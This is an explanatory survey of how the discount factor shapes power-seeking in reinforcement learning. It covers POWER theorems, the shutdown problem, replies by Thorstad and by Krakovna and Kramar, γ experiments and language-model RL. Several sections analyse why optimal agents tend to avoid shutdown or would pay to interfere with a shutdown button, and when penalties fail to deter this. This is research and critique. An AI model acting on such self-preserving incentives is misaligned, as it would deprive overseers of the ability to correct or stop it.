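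A state's POWER can also fall as γ rises. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, the agent can stay in state A or step to state B, but from B it has to return to A. With uniform rewards, the POWER of A is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ),

which falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1. A myopic agent considers only the next step and can pick the better of two rewards. A far-sighted agent that prefers B can collect B's reward only every other step.

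An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, is based on how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n and that the measure ignores γ. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it has no limit as n grows.

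### What "most reward functions" means

Uniform rewards are only one possible distribution. If the distribution contains only the reward function that gives 1 in the left terminal state and 0 elsewhere, going left is optimal whenever γ is above 0. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" without relying on any one distribution.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states. To compare two actions, we count the reward functions in each orbit that make one action optimal but not the other. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with the other, if its count is at least as high in every orbit. The same definition works for POWER, and for distributions of reward functions, whose values can be rearranged in the same way.

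The requirement that it hold in every orbit is strict, and the hub example with three exits fails it at γ = 0.5. The environment has six states, including the start. Let their rewards be −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000 in some order. Right is worth half of H plus half of M, and the rewards differ so much that the worse of the two largely determines the sum. Right is therefore better only if L is worse than both H and M, which happens in 45 per cent of the permutations. Left is optimal in the other 55 per cent, although right is optimal 62.5 per cent of the time at the same γ when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution.

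### Results for every discount factor

Suppose the left path also passes through an intermediate state, a corridor, before it reaches its single terminal state. The two paths now have the same timing, and right has two extra exits. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the corridor's reward with the hub's, and the left terminal state's reward with the first exit's, makes right better. After the swap, the agent can get on the right what it previously got on the left. On the left it can get only what the hub and the first exit used to offer, which was no better than the best option on the right before the swap.

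The swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one in the same orbit that favours right. Therefore, at any γ, no orbit has more reward functions favouring left than right. This is the idea behind Proposition 6.9 in Turner and colleagues. The proposition requires that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, that the copy come from swapping pairs of states, and that the agent have no other way from the start into either region.

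An "option" here is a policy's discounted count of visits to each state, so a copy must match in timing as well as in shape. The original hub example has no such copy because the left path reaches its terminal state one step before the right path can reach an exit.

Proposition 6.6 is the corresponding result for POWER. For most reward distributions, state A has at least as much POWER as state B if A's options contain a copy of B's options. The copy can leave out options that are not the single best for any reward function.

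As an application, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it removes options. Both propositions hold for any γ from 0 to 1. They guarantee that the smaller set of options is never optimal for more reward functions than the larger set, but they don't establish whether the margin grows with γ.

### Results without discounting

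Whether a policy is average-optimal depends only on its long-run behaviour, which Turner and colleagues describe by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. The paths no longer have to match in timing, so the results apply to many more environments.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach. If the first set contains a copy of the second, and the other patterns worth considering use different states, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the first set. Proposition 6.12 gives a similar result for POWER at γ = 1. If one state's reachable patterns contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions.

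The original hub example meets these conditions. If all six rewards are different, the highest of the four terminal rewards is on the left in exactly a quarter of the permutations, so right is optimal in the other three quarters. This holds even for the rewards from −1 to −100,000 that favoured left at γ = 0.5.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in another state, average-optimal policies tend not to settle in the first one. The corollary guarantees this only for a majority of reward permutations, but counting the permutations can give a stronger bound. If the agent can reach k such states and all the rewards are different, it will settle in a given one only if that state has the highest reward of the k, which happens in at most 1/k of the permutations.

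Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which designers often model as a terminal state. An agent can't leave such a state, so avoiding it in the long run means never entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or survive and reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Survival is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, although very few of those functions resemble the game's score. A robot can leave an ordinary resting place, so although the corollary implies that it tends not to idle forever at one particular spot, it may still pass through that spot.

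These results apply to average reward, not to discount factors below 1 such as γ = 0.99. POWER is continuous in γ, so if an action seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 for a particular reward distribution, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work. They conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

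### Whether the incentive grows with γ

It is tempting to conclude that less discounting always means more power-seeking. The paper contains no general theorem to that effect.

In the hub example with three exits, the probability that right is optimal rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.75 as γ goes from 0 to 1, but individual reward functions respond differently. The advantage of going right is linear in γ, so each reward function switches at most once. Of uniformly drawn reward functions, 30 per cent switch from left to right, 5 per cent switch from right to left, 45 per cent favour right throughout and 20 per cent favour left throughout. The increase of 0.25 is the difference between the two groups that switch.

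For example, let the left terminal state pay 0.9, the hub 1 and the best exit 0.5. Right is worth (1−γ) + 0.5γ per step after normalisation, so left is better when

0.9 > 1 − 0.5γ, or γ > 0.2.

A myopic agent goes to the hub for its immediate reward and keeps three exits open, while a far-sighted agent goes straight to a dead end. If the best exit's reward is below 0.5, the agent switches to the dead end at an even lower γ. If the dead end represents shutdown, raising γ makes this agent accept shutdown.

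Differences in POWER can also shrink as γ rises. By Proposition 5.5, if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The difference is small because a one-step delay matters little to a far-sighted agent. If a robot can move freely among neighbouring rooms, its POWER therefore depends less on which room it is in as γ rises, and large differences remain only where the robot can't easily go back.

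In some environments, seeking POWER is optimal for only a minority of reward functions. Appendix B of the paper gives an example with γ = 1 and uniformly distributed rewards, where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

A chain of three states, A, B and C, gives the same numbers. The agent can stay in any of them, or move from A to B and from B to C, but it can't move back. At the start it can enter at A or at B. Entering at A gives access to all three states, but wastes a step if the best plan is to end up in B or C. So the agent should enter at A only if staying there is best.

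In this chain, entering at B is worth an average of 1/2 + γ/6 per step after normalisation, so the probability that A is the better entrance is 1/2 − γ/6, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as γ rises from 0 to 1. Meanwhile, the POWER of A rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and the POWER of B stays at 2/3. A higher γ therefore widens the gap in POWER here but makes the POWER-seeking action less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues explain such cases by noting that POWER reflects the mean value over reward functions, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. Entering at A brings a large gain for the third of reward functions under which staying there is optimal, and delays the others by one step.

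### Patience and the shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) links patience and shutdown more directly. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first two theorems give conditions under which an agent that prefers one outcome will try to bring it about, and under which a useful agent will often have such a preference. The third theorem concerns how much the agent would sacrifice to interfere with the button when interference requires a sacrifice.

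It assumes that a number, the utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, so that a list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ describes a run. Its premises are:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two runs with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.
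- Minimal Patience: in at least one case, the agent accepts a loss now for a large enough gain later, and refuses a gain now that brings a large enough loss later.
- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.

The proof compares a run for which the agent is patient in this sense with a run that is identical until someone presses the button. If the agent prefers to continue, then by Minimal Patience it would rather give up some utility early and gain more later than continue as before. By Transitivity, it also prefers continuing with this early sacrifice to shutdown without it, so it would give up utility to keep the button unpressed. If the agent prefers shutdown, it would give up utility to have the button pressed, by the same reasoning.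 If it is indifferent, it would give up utility in some cases to prevent shutdown and in others to cause it. By Completeness, these are the only three possibilities.

An agent that maximises discounted return meets all these premises whenever γ is above 0. Suppose it earns 1 per step and nothing after shutdown, and someone will press the button just before step 10 unless the agent pays a cost now. Preventing this saves the rewards from step 10 onwards, so the agent will pay up to

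γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

That is about 0.002 at γ = 0.5, 3.5 at γ = 0.9, 90 at γ = 0.99 and 990 at γ = 0.999. If the agent instead lost 1 per step while running, it would give up the same amounts of reward to be shut down. The theorem shows that a more patient agent will give up more reward to influence the button, but not whether it will try to cause or prevent shutdown.

A designer might add a penalty for touching the button. A penalty of 50 would deter the agent at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99, and the agent's choice switches at about γ = 0.983. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained in a strong and general enough aversion to interference. Making the agent consider only its next step would also work, but Thornley expects such an agent to be of little use.

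Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to a premise of Thornley's first theorem, that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. An agent that respects human wishes may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, just as a dog may want to eat something but drop it on command. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could do harm. Pareto Indifference is open to the same objection, because it treats obeying and ignoring a request as equivalent if the utilities and shutdown time are the same. Thornley's worry about training in an aversion applies here too, but Thorstad replies that designers need that specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore requests and cause catastrophes.

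Thornley is exploring a different solution, which is to give up Completeness. The agent would then have no preference between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have worked towards this by training agents in small grid worlds to choose at random among the possible lengths. Thorstad points out that such an agent would still choose the short run part of the time, even when a longer run would let it do far more good.

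### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues state all their main theorems for optimal policies, and acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule takes some parameter, such as a reward function, and picks an outcome. The rule is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn each choice of A into a choice of B.

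In one example that doesn't involve rewards, a rule receives a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns A into B, so five of the six inputs lead to B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Under the general theorem, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A if n different permutations each turn every choice of A into a choice of B and no two of them lead to the same parameter. In the hub example, the only swap that turns an agent from left to right at γ = 0 is the one between the left terminal state and the hub, so the guaranteed ratio is 1:1. When γ is close enough to 1, swapping the left terminal state with any of the three exits works, so the guaranteed ratio rises to 3:1. Turner concludes more broadly that the share of parameters that lead to power-seeking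 grows with the amount of power at stake.

An agent's limited knowledge can change which state gives it more power. In an example in Turner and colleagues' Appendix C, one state leads easily to two terminal states. Another leads to three, but the agent can reach two of these only by finding a single action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has POWER 2/3 at the first state and 3/4 at the second. An agent that will never find the rare actions can reach only one terminal state from the second state, for an average reward of 1/2, so it has more power at the first.

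### Which goals an agent is likely to have

A result that holds for most permutations of a reward function doesn't predict which rewards an agent will have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a person who could help an old woman across the street but could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the permutations of that person's values, and adding more crimes would lower the share. Adding them wouldn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values to outcomes at random.

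Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a fuller reply by counting only the reward functions that make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. They suppose that the agent has learned one of these, each equally likely. It then faces a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and it can either shut down or carry on. All rewards are non-negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutting down only once.

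Training never tested the rewards of the new states, so permuting those rewards gives another reward function that fits the training equally well. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal, provided the discounted number of visits to that state is more than 1. With n such states, at least a fraction n/(n+1) of the reward functions that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

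This bound grows with γ. If the agent needs d steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ). A state one step away qualifies at any γ above 0, one 10 steps away qualifies above about 0.824, and one 100 steps away qualifies above about 0.966. If these are the only three candidate states, the guaranteed share that avoids shutdown is 1/2 at γ = 0.5, 2/3 at γ = 0.9 and 3/4 at γ = 0.99. These are lower limits, so the true share need not rise with each increase in γ.

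Thorstad rejects the assumption that all fitting reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before. Modern AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. Their bound provably grows with γ, but turning it into a probability for a real system requires evidence about which goals training produces.

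### How the model divides the world into states

What the theorems imply also depends on how the designer describes shutdown. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the options inside it include a copy of all the options outside it, and the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

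Suppose that in the hub example, left instead leads to a second hub with 97 harmless exits, while right still has three. In the limit as γ approaches 1, this change lowers the probability that right is optimal from 75 per cent to 3 per cent, although going left permanently takes the agent out of action in both versions.

An obvious reply is that a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike because it would see no important difference between them. Thorstad accepts this but argues that it also undermines the original argument, because the number of states is then a poor guide to behaviour. If 97 equivalent dream states count as one, the many ways of remaining switched on should also count as one wherever the agent is indifferent between them. Counting states is informative only if the states in the model correspond to outcomes whose rewards could really differ.

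Whether the agent prefers shutdown also depends on whether the shutdown reward repeats. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent receives it at every step after shutdown, so the shutdown state is valued like any other state the agent could remain in. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives it only once. A single reward of 10 for shutting down is then worth more than 1 per step for carrying on only if γ is below 0.9. If carrying on instead gives a reward of −1 per step, which their assumption of non-negative rewards excludes, the agent prefers shutdown at every γ.

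### From keeping options open to taking power from others

An agent that seeks POWER need not take anything from anyone. Thorstad points out that it could put itself in a better position to help people or save whales. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that resists shutdown does not necessarily try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues concede that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

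Thorstad also draws on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental divergence*, which likewise finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. On this view, no one can show that superintelligent agents will seek power in a troubling sense without saying more about what those agents want.

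Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for many goals contains some truth but may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner and colleagues' theorems also leave some options unranked. For example, if one path leads to three terminal states and another leads to four loops that each keep the agent alternating between two states forever, neither set contains a copy of the other, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't rank them.

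## Experiments that vary the discount factor in simulated tasks

Agents trained with different discount factors γ can behave differently because different policies are optimal, or because one value of γ makes learning easier. Most experiments train an agent at several values of γ and compare the scores, which mixes the two effects. A few separate them, either by comparing exact optimal policies or by using a task with the same optimal policy at every γ.

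### When the optimal policy itself changes

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) compared policies that were optimal for different values of γ in three small grid tasks. They scored each policy by its undiscounted reward over 12 steps. Because each policy was already optimal for its γ, none of the differences in score came from learning.

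In the first task, the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and a high γ gave the best score. In the second, the agent could collect a small object and a large one, but it had time for both only if it went to the small one first, and a low γ gave the best score.

A one-dimensional version shows why. A reward of 1 lies two steps to the left and a reward of 5 lies six steps to the right. An agent that goes left first collects the rewards at steps 2 and 10, for a total of 6. An agent that goes right first collects the 5 at step 6 but needs until step 14 for the other, so it scores 5. Going left first has the higher discounted return when

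1 − 4γ⁴ + γ⁸ > 0, or γ < 0.72.

An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers to get the 5 early, because its objective doesn't include the 12-step limit.

In the third task, wind pushes the agent left 40 per cent of the time, and the agent must choose between a risky short route and a safe detour. An intermediate γ scored best, but no γ reached the maximum, because the best action depends on the time left. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that the best discount factor can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

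*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, the agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and 200 four steps later. The later reward is better when γ is above (1/20)^(1/4), or about 0.473. The paper, which calculates the values at intervals of 0.1, places the switch at γ = 0.5. In the second, the agent chooses between 10 now and the sequence 0, 50, −50. The sequence is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the preference reverses twice as γ increases.

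Changing γ can also change how much information an agent gathers before it acts. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that considers only reward with one that also values information. On two tasks that require several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, making about six observations on Diagnosis and two on Bandit. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was higher than the reward-only planner's by 7 percentage points on Diagnosis and 22 on Bandit. On a third task, with only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ tested. These agents plan rather than learn, so easier learning doesn't explain the change.

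### An agent that knows its environment

The γ at which an agent's behaviour changes can differ from the γ at which the optimal policy changes, even when the agent does no learning. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated AIμ, an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected discounted reward. At each step the agent can take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 returns the agent to the start of the path.

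One experiment tested γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1 and recorded the total reward over 200 steps. The agent always took the instant reward when γ was 0.4 or lower, earning 792, and always waited when γ was 0.6 or higher, earning 33,000. At 0.5, it alternated erratically between the two.

Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two policies have similar values at γ = 0.5, so small planning errors decide between them, but the rewards they report do not support this. Always taking the instant reward is worth 4/(1−γ), and always waiting is worth 1000γ⁵/(1−γ⁶). At γ = 0.5, these values are 8 and about 31.7.

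| γ | Value of instant reward | Value of waiting | Simulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | Took the instant reward |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 10.3 | Took the instant reward |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 31.7 | Alternated |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 81.6 | Waited |

The exact switch point is about γ = 0.36. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth four times as much as not waiting, so a near-tie can't explain the erratic behaviour. A more likely cause is the planner, Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by averaging simulated runs. Many of those runs leave the path before the sixth step, which can make waiting look worse than it is.

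Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting, which weights a reward at time t by t^(−1.01), so that the agent becomes more far-sighted as time passes. The agent took the instant reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the delayed one, and eventually always waited. By the stated formula, however, waiting was already much better at the first step, when the delayed reward of 1,000 was worth about 164 and six instant rewards together were worth less than 10. The agent's shift to the delayed reward as discounting weakened was expected, but its timing probably reflects the planner or some detail of the code.

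With hyperbolic discounting, a higher κ discounts the future more steeply, so it should make the agent less willing to wait. Yet in their results, the agent waited only when κ was above 1.8. At exactly 1.8 it procrastinated forever, planning at every step to take the instant reward once more and then set off for the larger one.

### When the agent has little data

Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction that limited data favours a lower γ on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of 10 random actions. They estimated the rewards and transitions from each dataset and found the optimal policy of the estimated model at 11 values of γ from 0 to 0.99. They then evaluated each policy in the true MDP with γ = 0.99.

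The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. These values correspond to effective horizons of two or three steps, whereas the evaluation horizon was 100. The improvement came entirely from avoiding errors in the estimated model.

These numbers probably do not apply to other tasks. In these MDPs, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the effect of a decision fades within a few steps and planning further ahead gains little. In an environment where an agent must walk 100 steps to reach a better place, a γ of 0.6 would work very badly, however little data the agent had.

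*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the same kind of random MDPs and again found that intermediate values of γ worked best and that the best value rose with the amount of data. In *POMRL* (2022), where an agent learns a series of related tasks, the best γ rose with the number of samples per task. It also rose when the agent relied more on an accurate prior estimate of the transition probabilities.

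*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) adds that a shorter horizon may be enough when an agent can't tell states apart. In 10,000 random problems, the γ needed for the best long-run policy tended to fall as the number of distinct observations fell. If every state looks the same, the agent in effect chooses one action to repeat, so looking ahead does not help and γ = 0 is enough.

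Limited computation can have a similar effect to limited data. Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search planner an accurate model of a large task, in which a robot collects rock samples on a 7-by-8 grid, and varied how many steps ahead it looked. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward. The best depth rose as they increased the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

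They propose choosing γ by cross-validation. The agent plans with a model estimated from one part of the data, then evaluates the resulting policy with a model estimated from the rest. On 10,000 random MDPs, this did almost as well at each data size as the best of the three fixed values they compared (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99). They warn that a small validation set can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

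### A low γ as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering γ is equivalent to a common way of preventing overfitting. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values from experience, changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Written in terms of the evaluation discount γ_eval, this error equals

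(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s) ].

The first three terms in the brackets are the error at γ_eval with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty on the square of V(s) would. With γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the rewards are 10 per cent larger and the pull is 0.1 times V(s). The factor in front of the brackets only changes the learning rate.

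The agent makes the same updates whether one describes a low γ as a shorter horizon or as a regulariser. Even with unlimited data, its estimates would settle on values discounted by γ, and the resulting policy could be wrong for γ_eval.

Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 random 4-by-4 gridworlds. In one experiment the agent only had to estimate the value of a fixed policy at γ_eval = 0.99, so a change in the optimal policy could not affect the results. With little data, a lower γ gave much more accurate estimates. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared parameters, helped about as much.

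A low γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting state affected its later states for a long time. Both methods also improved the policies learned from small samples, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

In 2022, Hao Hu and colleagues extended this work to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. They argue that a lower γ also acts as a form of pessimism. If γ is read as a survival probability, using 0.9 instead of 0.99 is like assuming a 9 per cent chance at each step that all reward stops. In experiments on small MDPs and a standard set of offline tasks, they found that γ mattered most when the dataset was small or when the algorithm had no other safeguard against overestimating unfamiliar actions.

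### Why low discount factors fail with shared features

With a neural network, a very low γ often works badly even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated this problem with a row of 50 states. The agent earns a reward for leaving at the left end, and always moving left is optimal at every γ. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration played no part.

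When each state had its own value estimate, the agent learned the right policy at every γ. When neighbouring states shared features, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed when γ fell below a threshold. This threshold was higher when more states shared each feature. The features could represent the exact values at any γ, so the failure came from the learning process.

A common explanation was that a low γ makes the gap in value between the best and second-best actions too small. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times larger, but performance barely changed. They then added 100 to every value, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values, and again saw little change in performance.

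They propose instead that the gaps differ too much in size from one state to another. To see how large the difference can be, take a version with no randomness and a single reward of 1 at the left end. An agent that is k steps from the reward gets γᵏ⁻¹ by moving left. If it first moves right by mistake, it arrives two steps later, so the gap is

γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99, the gap next to the reward is about 1.6 times the gap 48 steps further away. At γ = 0.5, it is about 280 trillion times as large. Training a network to minimise its average error does little to make the tiny gaps accurate, but the policy in distant states depends on them.

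Taking logarithms removes the imbalance, because the logarithms of the two values differ by −2 ln γ at any distance from the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues built a learning method on this idea, and it solved the shared-feature task at low discount factors.

The next experiments compared the logarithmic method with the 2015 DQN algorithm on Atari games. Tests on six games used γ = 0.84, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The best value was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 and 25 steps. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 brought no improvement.

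The Atari results do not separate the two effects, because changing γ may also have changed the optimal policy. Van Seijen and colleagues doubt that a better match between the training objective and the game score fully explains the strong result at γ = 0.96.

### Simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether lower noise alone explains why PPO learns best with a critic discount below 1. They replaced each of the critic's training targets, a sum of rewards over the rest of the run, with one reward plus an estimate of the rewards that follow. This helped at γ = 1 in four tasks, but discounts below 1 still worked better.

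Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next. If the critic's estimates are accurate, more samples should reduce noise and improve performance. The extra samples generally did no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. Zhang and colleagues infer that a critic trained at γ = 1 makes poorer predictions for states it has not been trained on.

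Amit and colleagues trained a different algorithm, TD3, on similar robot tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience. They repeated each setting 20 times and judged the final policies by undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 on a four-legged robot.

They also tried L2 regularisation instead of a lower γ, keeping γ at 0.999. It improved performance more than a lower γ did in some tasks and less in others. Where it matched or beat a low γ, the agent did not need a shorter horizon, which suggests that the low γ was helping the agent learn rather than giving it a better objective.

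Many of these tasks reward the robot at every step for moving forward, so a policy optimized for only the next few steps may lose little reward. In a task with one distant reward, such a policy could miss it altogether. Amit and colleagues found that the results varied widely between tasks, and recommend searching for the best γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

### Sparse rewards

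The best γ also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Samiei and colleagues placed 40 rewards of 1 in two clusters on a grid and trained agents at ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. They judged each agent mainly by the undiscounted reward it collected per episode. When the clusters were tight, the best γ was 0.938, an effective horizon of 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, it rose to 0.969, or 32 steps. The best γ was also higher when there were fewer rewards.

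They then compared three tasks:

| Task | Step limit | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 rewards of 1 | 5,000 | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava | 2,500 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Reach a reward of 36 before it disappears, then collect eight rewards of 0.5 | 6,250 | 128 steps |

These experiments confirm that no single γ suits every task, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from a change in which policy is optimal. The agents had to learn from experience, and their value tables recorded only position and direction. An agent passing the same square twice could not tell from its table whether it had already taken the reward there. The best γ may therefore partly compensate for that missing information.

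The result at γ = 1 is also hard to interpret, because an undiscounted agent has no incentive to hurry and so may be more likely to run out of time.

### Raising or adapting γ during training

Amit and colleagues trace the practice of raising γ during training back to 1997. The best-known large-scale case is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned to play the video game Dota 2. In 2018, OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run.

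The game runs at 30 frames per second and the networks acted on every fourth frame, so one step lasted about 0.13 seconds.

| γ | Effective horizon | In game time | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 500 steps | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 steps | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

A match lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps. Even at γ = 0.9997, a reward at the end has only about 0.2 per cent of its full weight at the start. The agents therefore relied on intermediate rewards, such as those for gaining resources, as well as the reward for winning.

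OpenAI Five is evidence that gradually increasing γ can work in a very large system. But the agents' skill and experience changed along with γ, so a change in strategy during the run could have come from any of the three.

Other methods adjust γ automatically. In 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver had the agent tune γ by gradient descent while it learned. Amit and colleagues describe the resulting improvement in performance as significant. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the planning horizon from state to state. The agent learns where its model of the environment is unreliable and plans fewer steps ahead there, and it learned more efficiently than the baselines.

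Samiei and colleagues train several value estimates at once, each with its own γ. A small network assigns weights to the estimates in each state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The network learns these weights by reducing the prediction error for undiscounted reward.

They trained this agent on the three tasks in the table, one after another, switching every 4,000 episodes. Over ten runs, it earned 36 to 40 of the 40 available points, comparable to the best fixed γ for each task. In the third task it always reached the large reward but collected the small ones less consistently. In four runs the network gave more weight to one of the better discount factors, while in five others it gave more weight to poorer ones.

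The experimenters also reset the agent's exploration at each switch and chose a separate learning rate for each task, so the agent did not have to detect the task changes itself. They have not yet compared the method with other ways of adapting γ or tested it with neural-network value estimates.

An adaptive method still needs a standard by which to adjust γ. Here the designers chose undiscounted reward. If they had chosen a short-term measure, the same method could have learned low discount factors.

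## Discounting when language models are trained by reinforcement

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the state, so transitions are deterministic and all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually zero until the end, when it depends on the result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

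When the only reward comes at the end, γ affects the return only through the length of the answer. If all answers had the same length, discounting would shrink their rewards by the same factor and leave the optimal policy unchanged. But lengths vary a lot, and the usual values of γ heavily discount the rewards of long answers. A reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004 when γ = 0.99 and by about 0.37 when γ = 0.999.

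### Tokens, turns and whole interactions

Many language models now work as agents, writing a response that calls a tool, such as a search engine, then reading the result and writing another response. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a set of training environments for such agents, distinguishes three ways to define an action: as a single token, a whole response (one turn), or the whole interaction. The table shows how much the choice matters for a run of 20 turns with 500 tokens each.

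| One step is | Steps in the run | Weight of the final reward at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | 10,000 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 |
| A turn | 20 | about 0.8 | 0.998 |
| The whole interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

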